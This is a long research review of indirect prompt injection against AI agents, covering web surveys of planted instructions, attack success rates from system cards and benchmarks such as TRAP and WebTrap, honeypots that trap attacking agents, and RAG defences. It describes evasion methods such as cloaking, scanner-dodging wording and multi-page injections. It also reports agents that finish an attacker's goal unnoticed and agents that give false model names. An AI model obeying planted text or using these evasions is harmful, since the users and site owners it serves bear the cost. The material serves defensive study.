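Unit 42 and Sewani both describe indirect prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized", while Google mostly found individual site authors running experiments or pranks. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Google also found malicious pages, and the largest category in Unit 42's telemetry was nonsense output. In its conclusion, Unit 42 also describes attackers as "already experimenting", which is close to Google's view.

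The reports probably differ in emphasis partly because their samples differ. Common Crawl contains whatever its crawler came across, while a security company looks for threats to its customers and so should see more fraudulent sites. The companies' commercial interests also differ. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint end their reports by naming products that protect against these attacks. Google sells AI agents and has reason to reassure people about using them, although it reported that malicious cases were increasing.

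"Weaponized" fairly describes the scam advertisement, the betting-site imitation and the cryptocurrency sites that Mascellino reported on, because their operators were plainly trying to profit. The word doesn't fit the typical planted instruction well. Google's account of those instructions is better supported, since Khodayari and colleagues independently found many requests for random numbers and only 13 attempts to steal information.

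That could change quickly if ready-made tools become available, since attackers would no longer need much skill. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing such tools to target AI agents.

### What a search for known phrases misses

These surveys were likely to find crude attacks, because they use familiar phrases. An attacker who knows what scanners look for can word an instruction as a helpful tip or an ordinary step in directions. The scam advertisement used altered characters and several languages to avoid such filters. Google's finding of low sophistication is therefore partly a product of its method, which Google says might miss uncommon wording.

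The counts leave out almost all planted falsehoods. In 2024 the Pravda network alone published hundreds of times as many articles as the number of pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, but an article that merely repeats a false story would match none of the phrases they searched for. Eight pages per million is therefore a minimum for one kind of poisoned source and is not an estimate of how much of the web is poisoned.

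The malicious versions of cloaked pages are missing too, because Common Crawl's crawler would receive and store the harmless ones. Attackers who use cloaking are probably among the more capable ones, so their absence again makes attacks overall look cruder than they are.

Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google says that people have found planted instructions on social media and that it will cover them in a separate study. Khodayari and colleagues say they could not detect instructions inside images and may have missed those in languages other than English. None of these surveys cover private email, company document stores or the replies of online services.

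### Whether anyone has been harmed

None of these surveys identifies a person or company that lost anything because an AI agent obeyed a web page. Sewani writes that all ten cases end when "a real-world action executes", but documents no such action. The clearest confirmed harm from a planted instruction is the Cline incident, but that attack exploited a software company's own automated workflow rather than an agent that came across a malicious page while browsing for its user.

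A survey of web pages could not have found a victim, because an archive records a page's instructions but not what an agent did after reading them. Evidence of harm would have to come from agents' activity logs, payment records or complaints. Someone who lost $5,000 would probably notice and report it, so the lack of reports is some evidence that thefts of that size are rare. It is much weaker evidence that slanted recommendations are rare, because someone who chose a spa on an assistant's advice would have no reason to suspect that hidden text had influenced the advice.

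## How often agents obey planted instructions

Researchers need controlled tests to find out whether an agent would obey a planted instruction, because a survey of web pages can only record the instruction itself. In these tests, they give an agent an ordinary user task, such as summarising a calendar event, and plant an instruction in something the agent will read during the task. The instruction serves a goal that a real attacker might have, such as getting the agent to send a password to a stranger. The researchers define what counts as success, run many combinations of task and instruction, and report the attack success rate.

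Good tests also include runs with nothing planted, to measure how often the agent can finish the user's task. A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that the agent resisted, because an agent too weak to finish the user's task may also be too weak to finish the attacker's.

### Results from 2026

Most current figures come from system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

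The Decoder reports the results of two tests of Anthropic's models. One used 129 scenarios in which an agent controlled a browser. The other, from the security company Gray Swan, allowed attackers up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
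| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |

The table can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because the attacks and counting rules differ. Small gaps within one test may not mean much either. Anthropic applies its agent security results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 too, even though the two scored slightly differently. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

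The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but some attacks on its browser agent might still succeed. Even if attackers could break one scenario in 50, a random sample of 129 would contain no breakable ones about 7% of the time.

OpenAI tested Astra with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it built to find such weaknesses and also used to train Astra. Astra's score therefore shows that the training worked against this kind of attacker, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods. OpenAI's separate tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give harmful help, are a better check of whether resistance carries over to new attacks, because OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of the training.

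A flagship model's score also doesn't show how well the developer's other models resist attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that attacks against GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87% of the time. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, Sol obeyed planted instructions nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

Some older tests are now too easy to tell good models from better ones. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its latest model scored above 97% on several tests of browsing and developer tools. By September, OpenAI had dropped two sets of tests from its system cards because they no longer separated the models. A near-perfect score can therefore mean that a model is very resistant or that the test is out of date.

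### Diverting an agent and completing the attacker's goal

An agent may start to follow a planted instruction without finishing what the attacker wanted. WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, measured both outcomes for attackers who are ordinary users able to post text on a site. The attacks partially diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but agents completed the attacker's goal far less often.

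That gap could exist because agents notice that something is wrong and return to their task, or because they try to obey and get lost in the website's menus. Only the first is a form of security. An agent that fails because it navigates badly will become more dangerous as its developer makes it better at using websites.

#### TRAP counts a single click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* avoids this ambiguity by counting an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicks a planted button or link. The researchers used copies of six popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, with three ordinary tasks on each. They combined these 18 tasks with 35 planted texts to make 630 tests, and ran each test on six models.

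| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

The average was 25%, but all six models date from 2025, so the figures say little about the newest agents.

The researchers measured clicks because a click takes the agent to a site where the attacker controls everything it reads next. They cite a 2025 demonstration by Johann Rehberger, in which text planted in a GitHub issue sent OpenAI's Operator agent to a malicious site that then obtained the user's private data. But some of the agents that clicked might have refused the next request, so the 25% may overstate the share of users who would have lost data or money.

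The measure also leaves out some disruption. In another 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent read the planted text and then reached its limit of 35 steps without finishing. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent working, although weak agents such as Llama 4 Maverick might have got stuck anyway.

#### WebTrap measures both

In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded diversion and completion separately. They extended WASP's websites so that an agent had to go through six to ten pages to answer its user's question. They also simplified the controls needed for the attacker's goal, so that an agent would not look safe merely because it couldn't operate the site. Their attack, also called WebTrap, spreads its planted text over three pages, while the older attacks plant text on only one.

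The table shows results for the longest tasks on a copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code. The agent completed 96% of the user's tasks when no instructions were planted.

| Attack | Took at least one step towards the attacker's goal | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, general text | 88% | 33% | 54% |
| WASP, text adapted to the user's task | 92% | 58% | 42% |
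| WebTrap | 96% | 67% | 75% |

The gap that WASP reported also appears here, but it is much smaller for the two more effective attacks. The gap seems to depend partly on how much work the attacker asks for. In a pilot study with 20 runs per setting, agents followed one-step detours more often than detours of several steps.

WebTrap's lead in this table, 67% to 58%, is uncertain because it may amount to only two runs. The percentages are consistent with 24 runs per attack. The lead was wider on shorter, medium-length tasks on the same site, where WebTrap achieved its goal 58% of the time, compared with 25% for the best older attack.

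Across all the website tests, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 47.62% of WebTrap runs, compared with 17.46% for the best of the six older attacks. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have no reason to suspect an attack in those runs, so a finished task is poor evidence that the agent ignored the planted text.

These results come mainly from one open model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which is older than the models in the system cards. They show that a completed attack can be hard to notice, but can't show how often WebTrap would work on a current commercial agent.

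### Why one model can have several success rates

How often agents obey planted instructions depends most on the attacker. TRAP used a fixed set of planted texts, which makes comparisons between models fair and easy to repeat, but an adaptive attacker can see an attack fail and try something else.

OpenAI tested how much the attacker matters by recreating scenarios from an earlier study by Dziemian and colleagues. Human red-teamers, who specialise in finding such weaknesses, and GPT-Red each attacked GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. A developer with only the human results would have thought the model much safer than it was.

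OpenAI had trained GPT-Red on different scenarios and goals, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack, not the chance that any one attack would work, so it can't be compared with Astra's 0.21%. GPT-5.1 is also a 2025 model.

Fixed attacks also become outdated as developers train against them. The Hacker News describes a type of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker there is the user, so the figures don't measure resistance to poisoned pages, but they show how quickly a known method's success rate can fall. A benchmark built on such a method might therefore exaggerate how much safer a model has become.

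How often an agent obeys planted instructions also depends on its tools and surroundings. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, but on coding and computer use it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. An overall score could therefore mislead a company that wants the model for only one kind of work.

Small changes to a page can affect how often agents obey planted instructions. In TRAP, planted buttons worked more than three times as often as planted links, and mentioning the user's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. The main TRAP results did not include attacks tailored to the user's task, so they may understate the success of an attacker who can guess why agents visit a page. This is often easy to guess, since most agents that open a product page are there to compare or buy the product.

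Some tests measure the model alone, while others include safeguards around it, such as a filter that checks incoming text. VentureBeat reports figures for both from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Both figures are high because the attackers had so many attempts.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

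Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The table shows the results for other success rates and numbers of attempts, with Astra's rate in the last row.

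| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Real attempts are often not independent. In Anthropic's February figures, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been about 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. In the test, attackers needed about 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

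The likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over easy and hard cases. If an agent always obeyed in 18 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 82, the success rate would be 18% whether each scenario was attempted once or 200 times. The real test fell somewhere between this extreme and one where every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The agent probably obeyed right away in some scenarios and only after many attempts in others, while in about a fifth it seems not to have obeyed in any of the 200 attempts.

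The formula can also give too low an answer if an attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, because later attempts then become more likely to succeed than the first.

Agents built on the same model are likely to react in similar ways to the same poisoned page. If 100 of them read it, most may obey or none may, depending on whether the model resists that wording. An attacker can find out which is more likely by testing the page on the same model before publishing it, so the average success rate of many untested attacks may understate the danger from one carefully prepared page.

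Most agents probably meet few attacks, since planted instructions are rare on the open web and many are crude or harmless. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use. That chance also depends on how often an agent meets a serious attack, which varies with its job. An agent that reads every email sent to a company's public address will meet far more serious attacks than one that checks train times.

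The formula also shows why a published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks, with adaptive attackers who had 200 attempts per scenario. If attackers broke only 0.41% of the scenarios, the model is extremely hard to attack. If instead 0.41% of all individual attempts succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the model is fairly vulnerable, because attackers would break a typical scenario about 56% of the time.

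### Whether more capable models resist better

Newer models have generally resisted planted instructions better than older models from the same developer. Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gain over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection. In TRAP, the two models that completed the most ordinary tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were also less vulnerable than most of the others. Planted texts that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, which suggests that GPT-5 had few weaknesses that the others lacked.

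More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting planted instructions. DeepSeek-R1 completed more of TRAP's ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, but it also obeyed the planted text much more often. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest success rate, but the model completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so the low rate probably reflects low capability more than resistance.

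Models released together are useful to compare because their developer probably trained them in similar ways. TechRepublic reports attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol did slightly worse than the others, though it appears to be the most capable. The gaps are small, but they don't support the idea that the strongest model resists attacks best. In the next generation the order was reversed, with Astra far ahead of GPT-6 Sol.

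Security training probably explains much of the improvement. OpenAI says it strengthened Astra by training it against an automated attacker. Developers tend to improve their models' abilities and defences at the same time, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show how much capability contributes by itself. That would require comparing models with equal ability but different security training, or with different ability but the same security training.

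A more capable agent can also do more harm when an attack succeeds. The agents tested in WASP often failed to finish the attacker's task, and a better agent that obeyed the same instruction would be more likely to finish it. Stronger models may also make better attackers, as GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 suggest. A falling attack success rate therefore doesn't guarantee less harm, especially if users respond by giving their agents more access.

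Nor does resistance to planted instructions protect an agent from everything else on a poisoned page, as Choi and colleagues found with forged data.

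## Decoys that site owners and defenders set for agents

Some people plant text for AI agents as a defense. Website owners use the same techniques as attackers to detect or repel automated visitors, and security researchers use them to study agents that try to break into computers. Most call their traps honeypots, in the word's older sense.

### Text that asks an AI visitor to reveal itself

The simplest decoy is an instruction for any AI reading it to include a particular phrase in its reply. Site owners put these instructions in forms, sign-up pages, forums and support chats. A person replying without AI has no reason to write the phrase, and a bot that fills in fields by fixed rules can't understand the request. A reply containing the phrase therefore suggests that a language model wrote it.

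In their web survey, Khodayari and colleagues classed 3,096 planted instructions as attempts to identify AI bots and 4,093 as attempts to protect data. The table shows the main types, some of which overlap.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the reuse of personal information | 2,141 | 1,501 |
| Assert copyright | 2,051 | 357 |
| Ask an AI to include a phrase in its reply | 2,499 | 228 |
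| Lead an AI into another revealing action (honeypot) | 598 | 18 |

The 598 honeypots appear on only 41 pages. They typically contain an instruction for the agent to contact an outside address, so the site owner can detect an AI that reads the page but posts no reply.

The survey counted these instructions but not the AI visitors they caught. A reply that contains the phrase is good evidence of an AI, but most models in the summarising test ignored planted instructions, so a reply without it is weak evidence of a person.

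### Pages that waste a crawler's time

A site can also waste an unwanted crawler's time without giving it any instructions. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a free, optional service from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that seems to be ignoring a site owner's wishes, it adds hidden links to the pages it sends the crawler. The links lead to a maze of AI-generated pages, which the crawler wastes time and computing power collecting. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a blocked crawler's operator knows to try something else.

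The maze contains real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare didn't want to add misinformation to the web. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, a help page updated in August 2026, says the links carry "nofollow" tags. These tags signal that crawlers shouldn't follow a link, so a crawler that obeys them should stay out of the maze.

Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into a maze of irrelevant text, so any visitor that does is almost certainly a bot. It uses these visits to improve its bot detection. But the test doesn't distinguish an AI from a simple program that follows every link. Cloudflare shows the links only to visitors it already suspects of being AI scrapers, so it identifies AI crawlers mostly by that earlier check. The announcement gives no figures for how many crawlers the maze has caught or how much of their resources it has wasted.

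### Palisade's decoy servers

Security researchers have the harder job of finding a few AI agents among millions of automated break-in attempts. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran at ten internet addresses. The servers appeared to run a vulnerable version of SSH, a service for logging in to remote computers. Some had names that suggested sensitive government work.

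The researchers planted instructions for an AI to enter an unusual command in the login message, the output of common commands and some of the files. Visitors that entered it then saw a question about their original instructions or goals. An ordinary bot would carry on with its script. A person could also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured response times too. Their own test agents, built on GPT-4o, usually responded within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so speed alone couldn't identify an AI.

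In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight seemed to involve an AI. In one of these, the visitor followed the planted instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this visitor was probably a person.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public dashboard, showed 16.6 million interactions by December 2025. Of these, 14 had passed the planted-text test, and three of the 14 had also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, and eight of them came from just two, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

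These counts could also be too low. An agent that ignores the planted text looks like an ordinary bot, and one that reasons for longer than the GPT-4o test agents could fail the timing test. The decoys also covered only one kind of service. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write, in a report led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that researchers know very little about how to recognise attacking agents. They recommend that governments and philanthropists fund research on agent honeypots, and that current honeypot operators start collecting data on agents.

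### Decoys that identify the model

A defender may also want to know which model is behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding out. They built a decoy server that seemed to hold login keys and had agents using five models attack it. In one version, they planted a written request for the agent to send its model's name to a particular address. In the other, the server wouldn't open a session until the agent entered its model's name in a field, as though the connection protocol required it. Agents gave their model's true name in none of the 30 runs with the planted request and in 14 of the 15 runs with the required field.

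The agents recognised the planted text as prompt injection in all 21 runs that the researchers could analyse for this, and in 12 of those they then called the server a trap. But across the 30 runs they still sent 27 messages to the address, some of them blank or with a placeholder name. Planted text may therefore reveal that an AI is present even if it can't reveal which one, and Palisade's servers only have to detect that an AI is present. The wording came from a published benchmark, so new wording might work better.

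Pasquini and colleagues then tested the required field on 15 models, using three decoys. Agents often gave a false name, usually that of a retired model, so the researchers took the first plausible name that wasn't on a list of common fakes. This identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Two of the decoys also made agents write short work notes before releasing the keys. When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models, which raised accuracy on those two decoys slightly, to between 90% and 92%.

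An attacker can defeat the required field by telling the agent to lie. Agents told to use a false name did so in 92% of runs. The researchers could still identify the right model from writing style alone in 77% of runs, but they tested only six models on one decoy, already had samples of each model's writing from that decoy, and didn't tell the agents to disguise their style.

A small deployment on the internet has recorded a few real attack attempts. In one, the decoy identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1, which the researchers had not included in their tests. They have no independent way to confirm the name.

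Attackers can also tell their agents to look for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an agent identified publicly available honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list.

Some defenders try to stop the agent as well as watch it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, describes 15 techniques, including false trails and loops that keep an agent busy. Most of the techniques don't use planted instructions. The paper also shows how to get an agent to run code that could give the defender access to the attacker's computers. Pasquini and colleagues regard such counterattacks as a form of "hack-back" that defenders can't generally use.

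### How traps affected agents in AgentLSD

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much decoys hinder an agent. The researchers built 11 websites as hacking exercises, each with a security flaw that an agent could exploit to obtain a secret code, called a flag. Agents attempted the exercises with and without a trap added to the site. The flaw and the route to the flag stayed the same, so the researchers could measure the effect of the trap.

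They used 14 traps in five families:

| Family | Traps | How they work | Effect on flags captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 4 | Point to a false target, such as a fake administrator's page | Large loss |
| Exploration bait | 3 | Advertise a tempting file or page | Large loss |
| False validation | 3 | Make a wrong result look confirmed | Moderate loss |
| Time sink | 3 | Suggest pointless extra work | Little change |
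| False authority | 1 | Makes a hint look official | Little change |

Six models first attempted the exercises without traps: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4 31B. Together they captured 41% of the flags. The researchers then tested Gemma, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS with all 14 traps, but to save money they tested GPT-5 with only the five that had done the most damage to the other models. The reported results cover the five exercises that the models had solved most often.

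Gemma captured almost as many flags with traps as without them. DeepSeek and GPT-5 lost some, and GPT-OSS lost the most, typically half to two-thirds of its flags when it faced goal hijacks or exploration bait. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that resistance to traps follows general ability, but their data only partly support this, because Gemma was the least affected by traps even though GPT-5 did best on the original exercises.

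Traps slowed the agents more consistently than they stopped them. A successful run usually took 10 to 30 turns without a trap, and agents that still captured the flag with one typically needed about 20 more. One false-validation page added 39 turns to an exercise that Gemma normally finished in about ten, though Gemma still solved it every time. The delay could help a defender if it gives someone time to notice the intrusion.

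The researchers also recorded whether agents visited the decoy pages:

| Model | Runs with a decoy visit | Success after a visit | Success without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but did just as well afterwards. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, while DeepSeek and Gemma spent about four. Golinelli and colleagues infer that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it. This is plausible, but an agent that is already struggling will explore more and so may open more decoys, which could explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS and Gemma.

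The researchers ran only five trials per combination and no significance tests. They also didn't test adding harmless text, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the deception itself. The agents had no warning about traps and might have done better with one.

Golinelli and colleagues focused mainly on attackers using such traps against agents that investigate security problems. A criminal could add a decoy page to a malicious server to waste an investigator's time, just as a company could use one to delay an intruder.

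### The dispute over defensive text

Site owners plant text partly because they can't reliably control what crawlers fetch. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may fetch, but crawlers can ignore it. Bots that collect training data often do, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Scraping the Web?*, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents don't follow it consistently either. AI crawlers also generate heavy traffic. In March 2025, Cloudflare reported more than 50 billion requests a day from them, just under 1% of all the web requests it saw.

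The owners' complaint is reasonable, but the text they plant can also affect people. Blind people's screen readers use the accessibility tree, which can include text that sighted visitors can't see. If a hidden instruction in a job application doesn't say that it is for AI systems, a blind applicant might follow it and the employer might mistake them for a bot. AgentLSD's software can put traps in accessibility labels. This is harmless in an exercise, but on a public site it would expose blind visitors to the traps.

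Planted text also affects agents working for ordinary readers. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an article may get random numbers because the publisher wanted to spoil a company's training data. Cloudflare reduces this risk by showing its decoy links only to suspected scrapers and exempting verified crawlers, but sites that send planted text to every visitor don't limit the risk in this way.

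Defensive text may also make AI systems less likely to respect site owners' honest requests. All but 12 of the data-protection instructions in the survey told the model to abandon its current task, which is also how many attacks begin, though the search would have missed politely worded notices. A model usually can't verify who wrote a page, so training it to obey publishers' commands also makes it easier for criminals to control. It is safer to train models and filters to reject commands from both. If many publishers word their notices as commands, filters may learn to treat any note addressed to AI as an attack, including a request not to reuse someone's personal details.

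## Screening sources and comparing retrieved passages

Developers can build defenses against poisoned pages into the agent's software instead of relying on the model alone. Before the model answers, the software can choose which sites to read, remove hidden text from the pages it fetches, scan the rest for signs of an attack and compare passages with one another. Comparing passages matters most for planted falsehoods, which contain no command for a scanner to find.

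### Choosing which sources to read

The strictest option is an approved list, which limits the agent to sites that somebody has checked. Such a list would have kept agents away from both sites Zscaler tested, the fake Python library and the imitation of DeBank. It does much less against text that strangers post on approved sites. For example, few coding agents could do without GitHub, which hosted the malicious repositories that Island studied. A short list also leaves an agent with little to read on obscure subjects.

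Blocking known bad sites is less restrictive, but the agent may still encounter the same falsehood elsewhere. This may have happened when GDI excluded known sites from Claude's search results.

Software can also check how long a domain has existed. A minimum age would have blocked the new sites in the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues, but not their pages on established domains. It would also block legitimate new sites, such as the documentation for a library released last month.

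Researchers disagree about whether a high search ranking is a sign of reliability. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that it is, because search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, refuse to rely on rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both. The papers share three authors, so the difference may reflect a change of mind or just a different starting assumption. Rankings are probably a useful signal on well-covered subjects, where a planted page has to outrank many good ones. They mean little in a data void, where a planted page may rank first because it has so little competition.

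A provenance record shows where a text came from, who published it and when it entered the system. It can expose an imitation of DeBank, but it can't show that a claim is true. For example, it would correctly trace Germain's false hot dog ranking to Germain's website. Provenance is more useful in a company's document store, where an administrator can use it to find everything a compromised account has uploaded.

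Developers can also supply a source they know to be genuine. In Zscaler's test, no model trusted the DeBank imitation when it could also read the official site. An agent's software could therefore store the official addresses of the banks, shops and package registries it deals with, and give the model the genuine page whenever one of those names comes up. This takes little work and seems promising, but it can't help with something like the fake library, which has no genuine version.

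### Cleaning a page before the model reads it

The basic rule for cleaning a page is to keep only what a person would see. About 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Much of the rest was hidden by styling, so the cleaning software also has to work out how the page would look. Saxton's text extractor didn't do this, so it passed on the white text from the page about bins.

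Perfect cleaning would have removed nearly every instruction in that survey, because so few were visible. But attackers can respond by making their instructions visible. Cleaning can also remove useful material, such as the written description of a chart shown only as a picture.

Reducing a page to plain text can also make models more likely to obey any remaining instructions, probably because it removes the markup that shows where each passage came from. It therefore makes sense to remove the hidden text first and keep the labels on the rest, so that the model can still recognize a customer's review as a review. The labels must be hard to imitate, since Choi and colleagues deceived agents with text that only looked like a separate button or comment. Random identifiers, like those in ChatGPT Atlas, make such forgery harder.

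Cleaning does nothing about falsehoods in visible text. The invented flood barrier results would pass through untouched.

### Detectors and their error rates

A detector examines text and flags it if it seems planted. The two error rates that matter are the share of poisoned texts it misses and the share of clean texts it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate).

Published detection rates vary widely. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught only about a third of the planted instructions in the test by Choi and colleagues. The checking model in the CorruptRAG tests caught nearly all planted instructions but few planted falsehoods.

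Some detectors look for odd wording by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. This works poorly when false text is fluent. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found that the perplexity of clean and planted texts overlapped considerably. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two perplexity limits on Natural Questions, and both missed every planted text. On the study's other two question sets, the stricter limit wrongly flagged up to 80% of clean texts.

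TRACE, a newer detector, looks for an answer that several passages seem to promote. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it measures which words in each passage most influence the model's answer and raises an alert if the same words are influential in several passages. TRACE caught more than 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested, and at different settings its false-positive rate was as low as 7.7%. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean searches.

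#### Why most alerts can be false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *b* be the share of pages that are poisoned, *t* the share of poisoned pages that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose an agent reads a million pages and, as in the web survey, eight of them contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 99% of poisoned pages will probably find all eight. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the clean pages, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in 1,250 will be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about eight clean pages per million.

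The table shows how the result changes when poisoned pages are more common. The detector is the same in each row.

| Poisoned pages | Real finds per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

The last row is realistic for a question that an attacker has targeted, because an agent reads the ten or so pages its search returns, not a random sample of the web. If one of those pages is planted, the rate is one in ten. A detector could therefore be useful for checking the results of a risky search even if it is useless for scanning the whole web, where Google found that most of its matches were harmless.

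The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Dropping one clean page out of ten usually does little harm, but asking a person to investigate each alert soon becomes unworkable. At a 13% false-positive rate, a company assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would produce about 130 false alarms. Chen and colleagues say that false alerts will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and they recommend TRACE as a first check before a closer one, not as an automatic block.

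#### Attackers who adapt

In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they examined by adapting their attacks to each one. Developers have since trained models against automated attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but filters remain vulnerable. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested planted documents that avoid the patterns filters usually look for. Averaged over seven defences, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5. It used ten planted documents per question, which is more than many attackers could manage.

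Other researchers have looked for defences that work no matter what the attacker writes. The best known is RobustRAG (2024), and papers such as *PRA-RAG* (2026) continue work on the idea.

### RobustRAG and its guarantee

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a planted passage can discredit the others. RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues, asks the model the question separately for each passage, showing it only that passage. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

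The system combines the separate answers in one of three ways:

- For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote.
- For short answers, it counts the keywords in each answer, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer from those that remain. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so repeating a word doesn't help an attacker.
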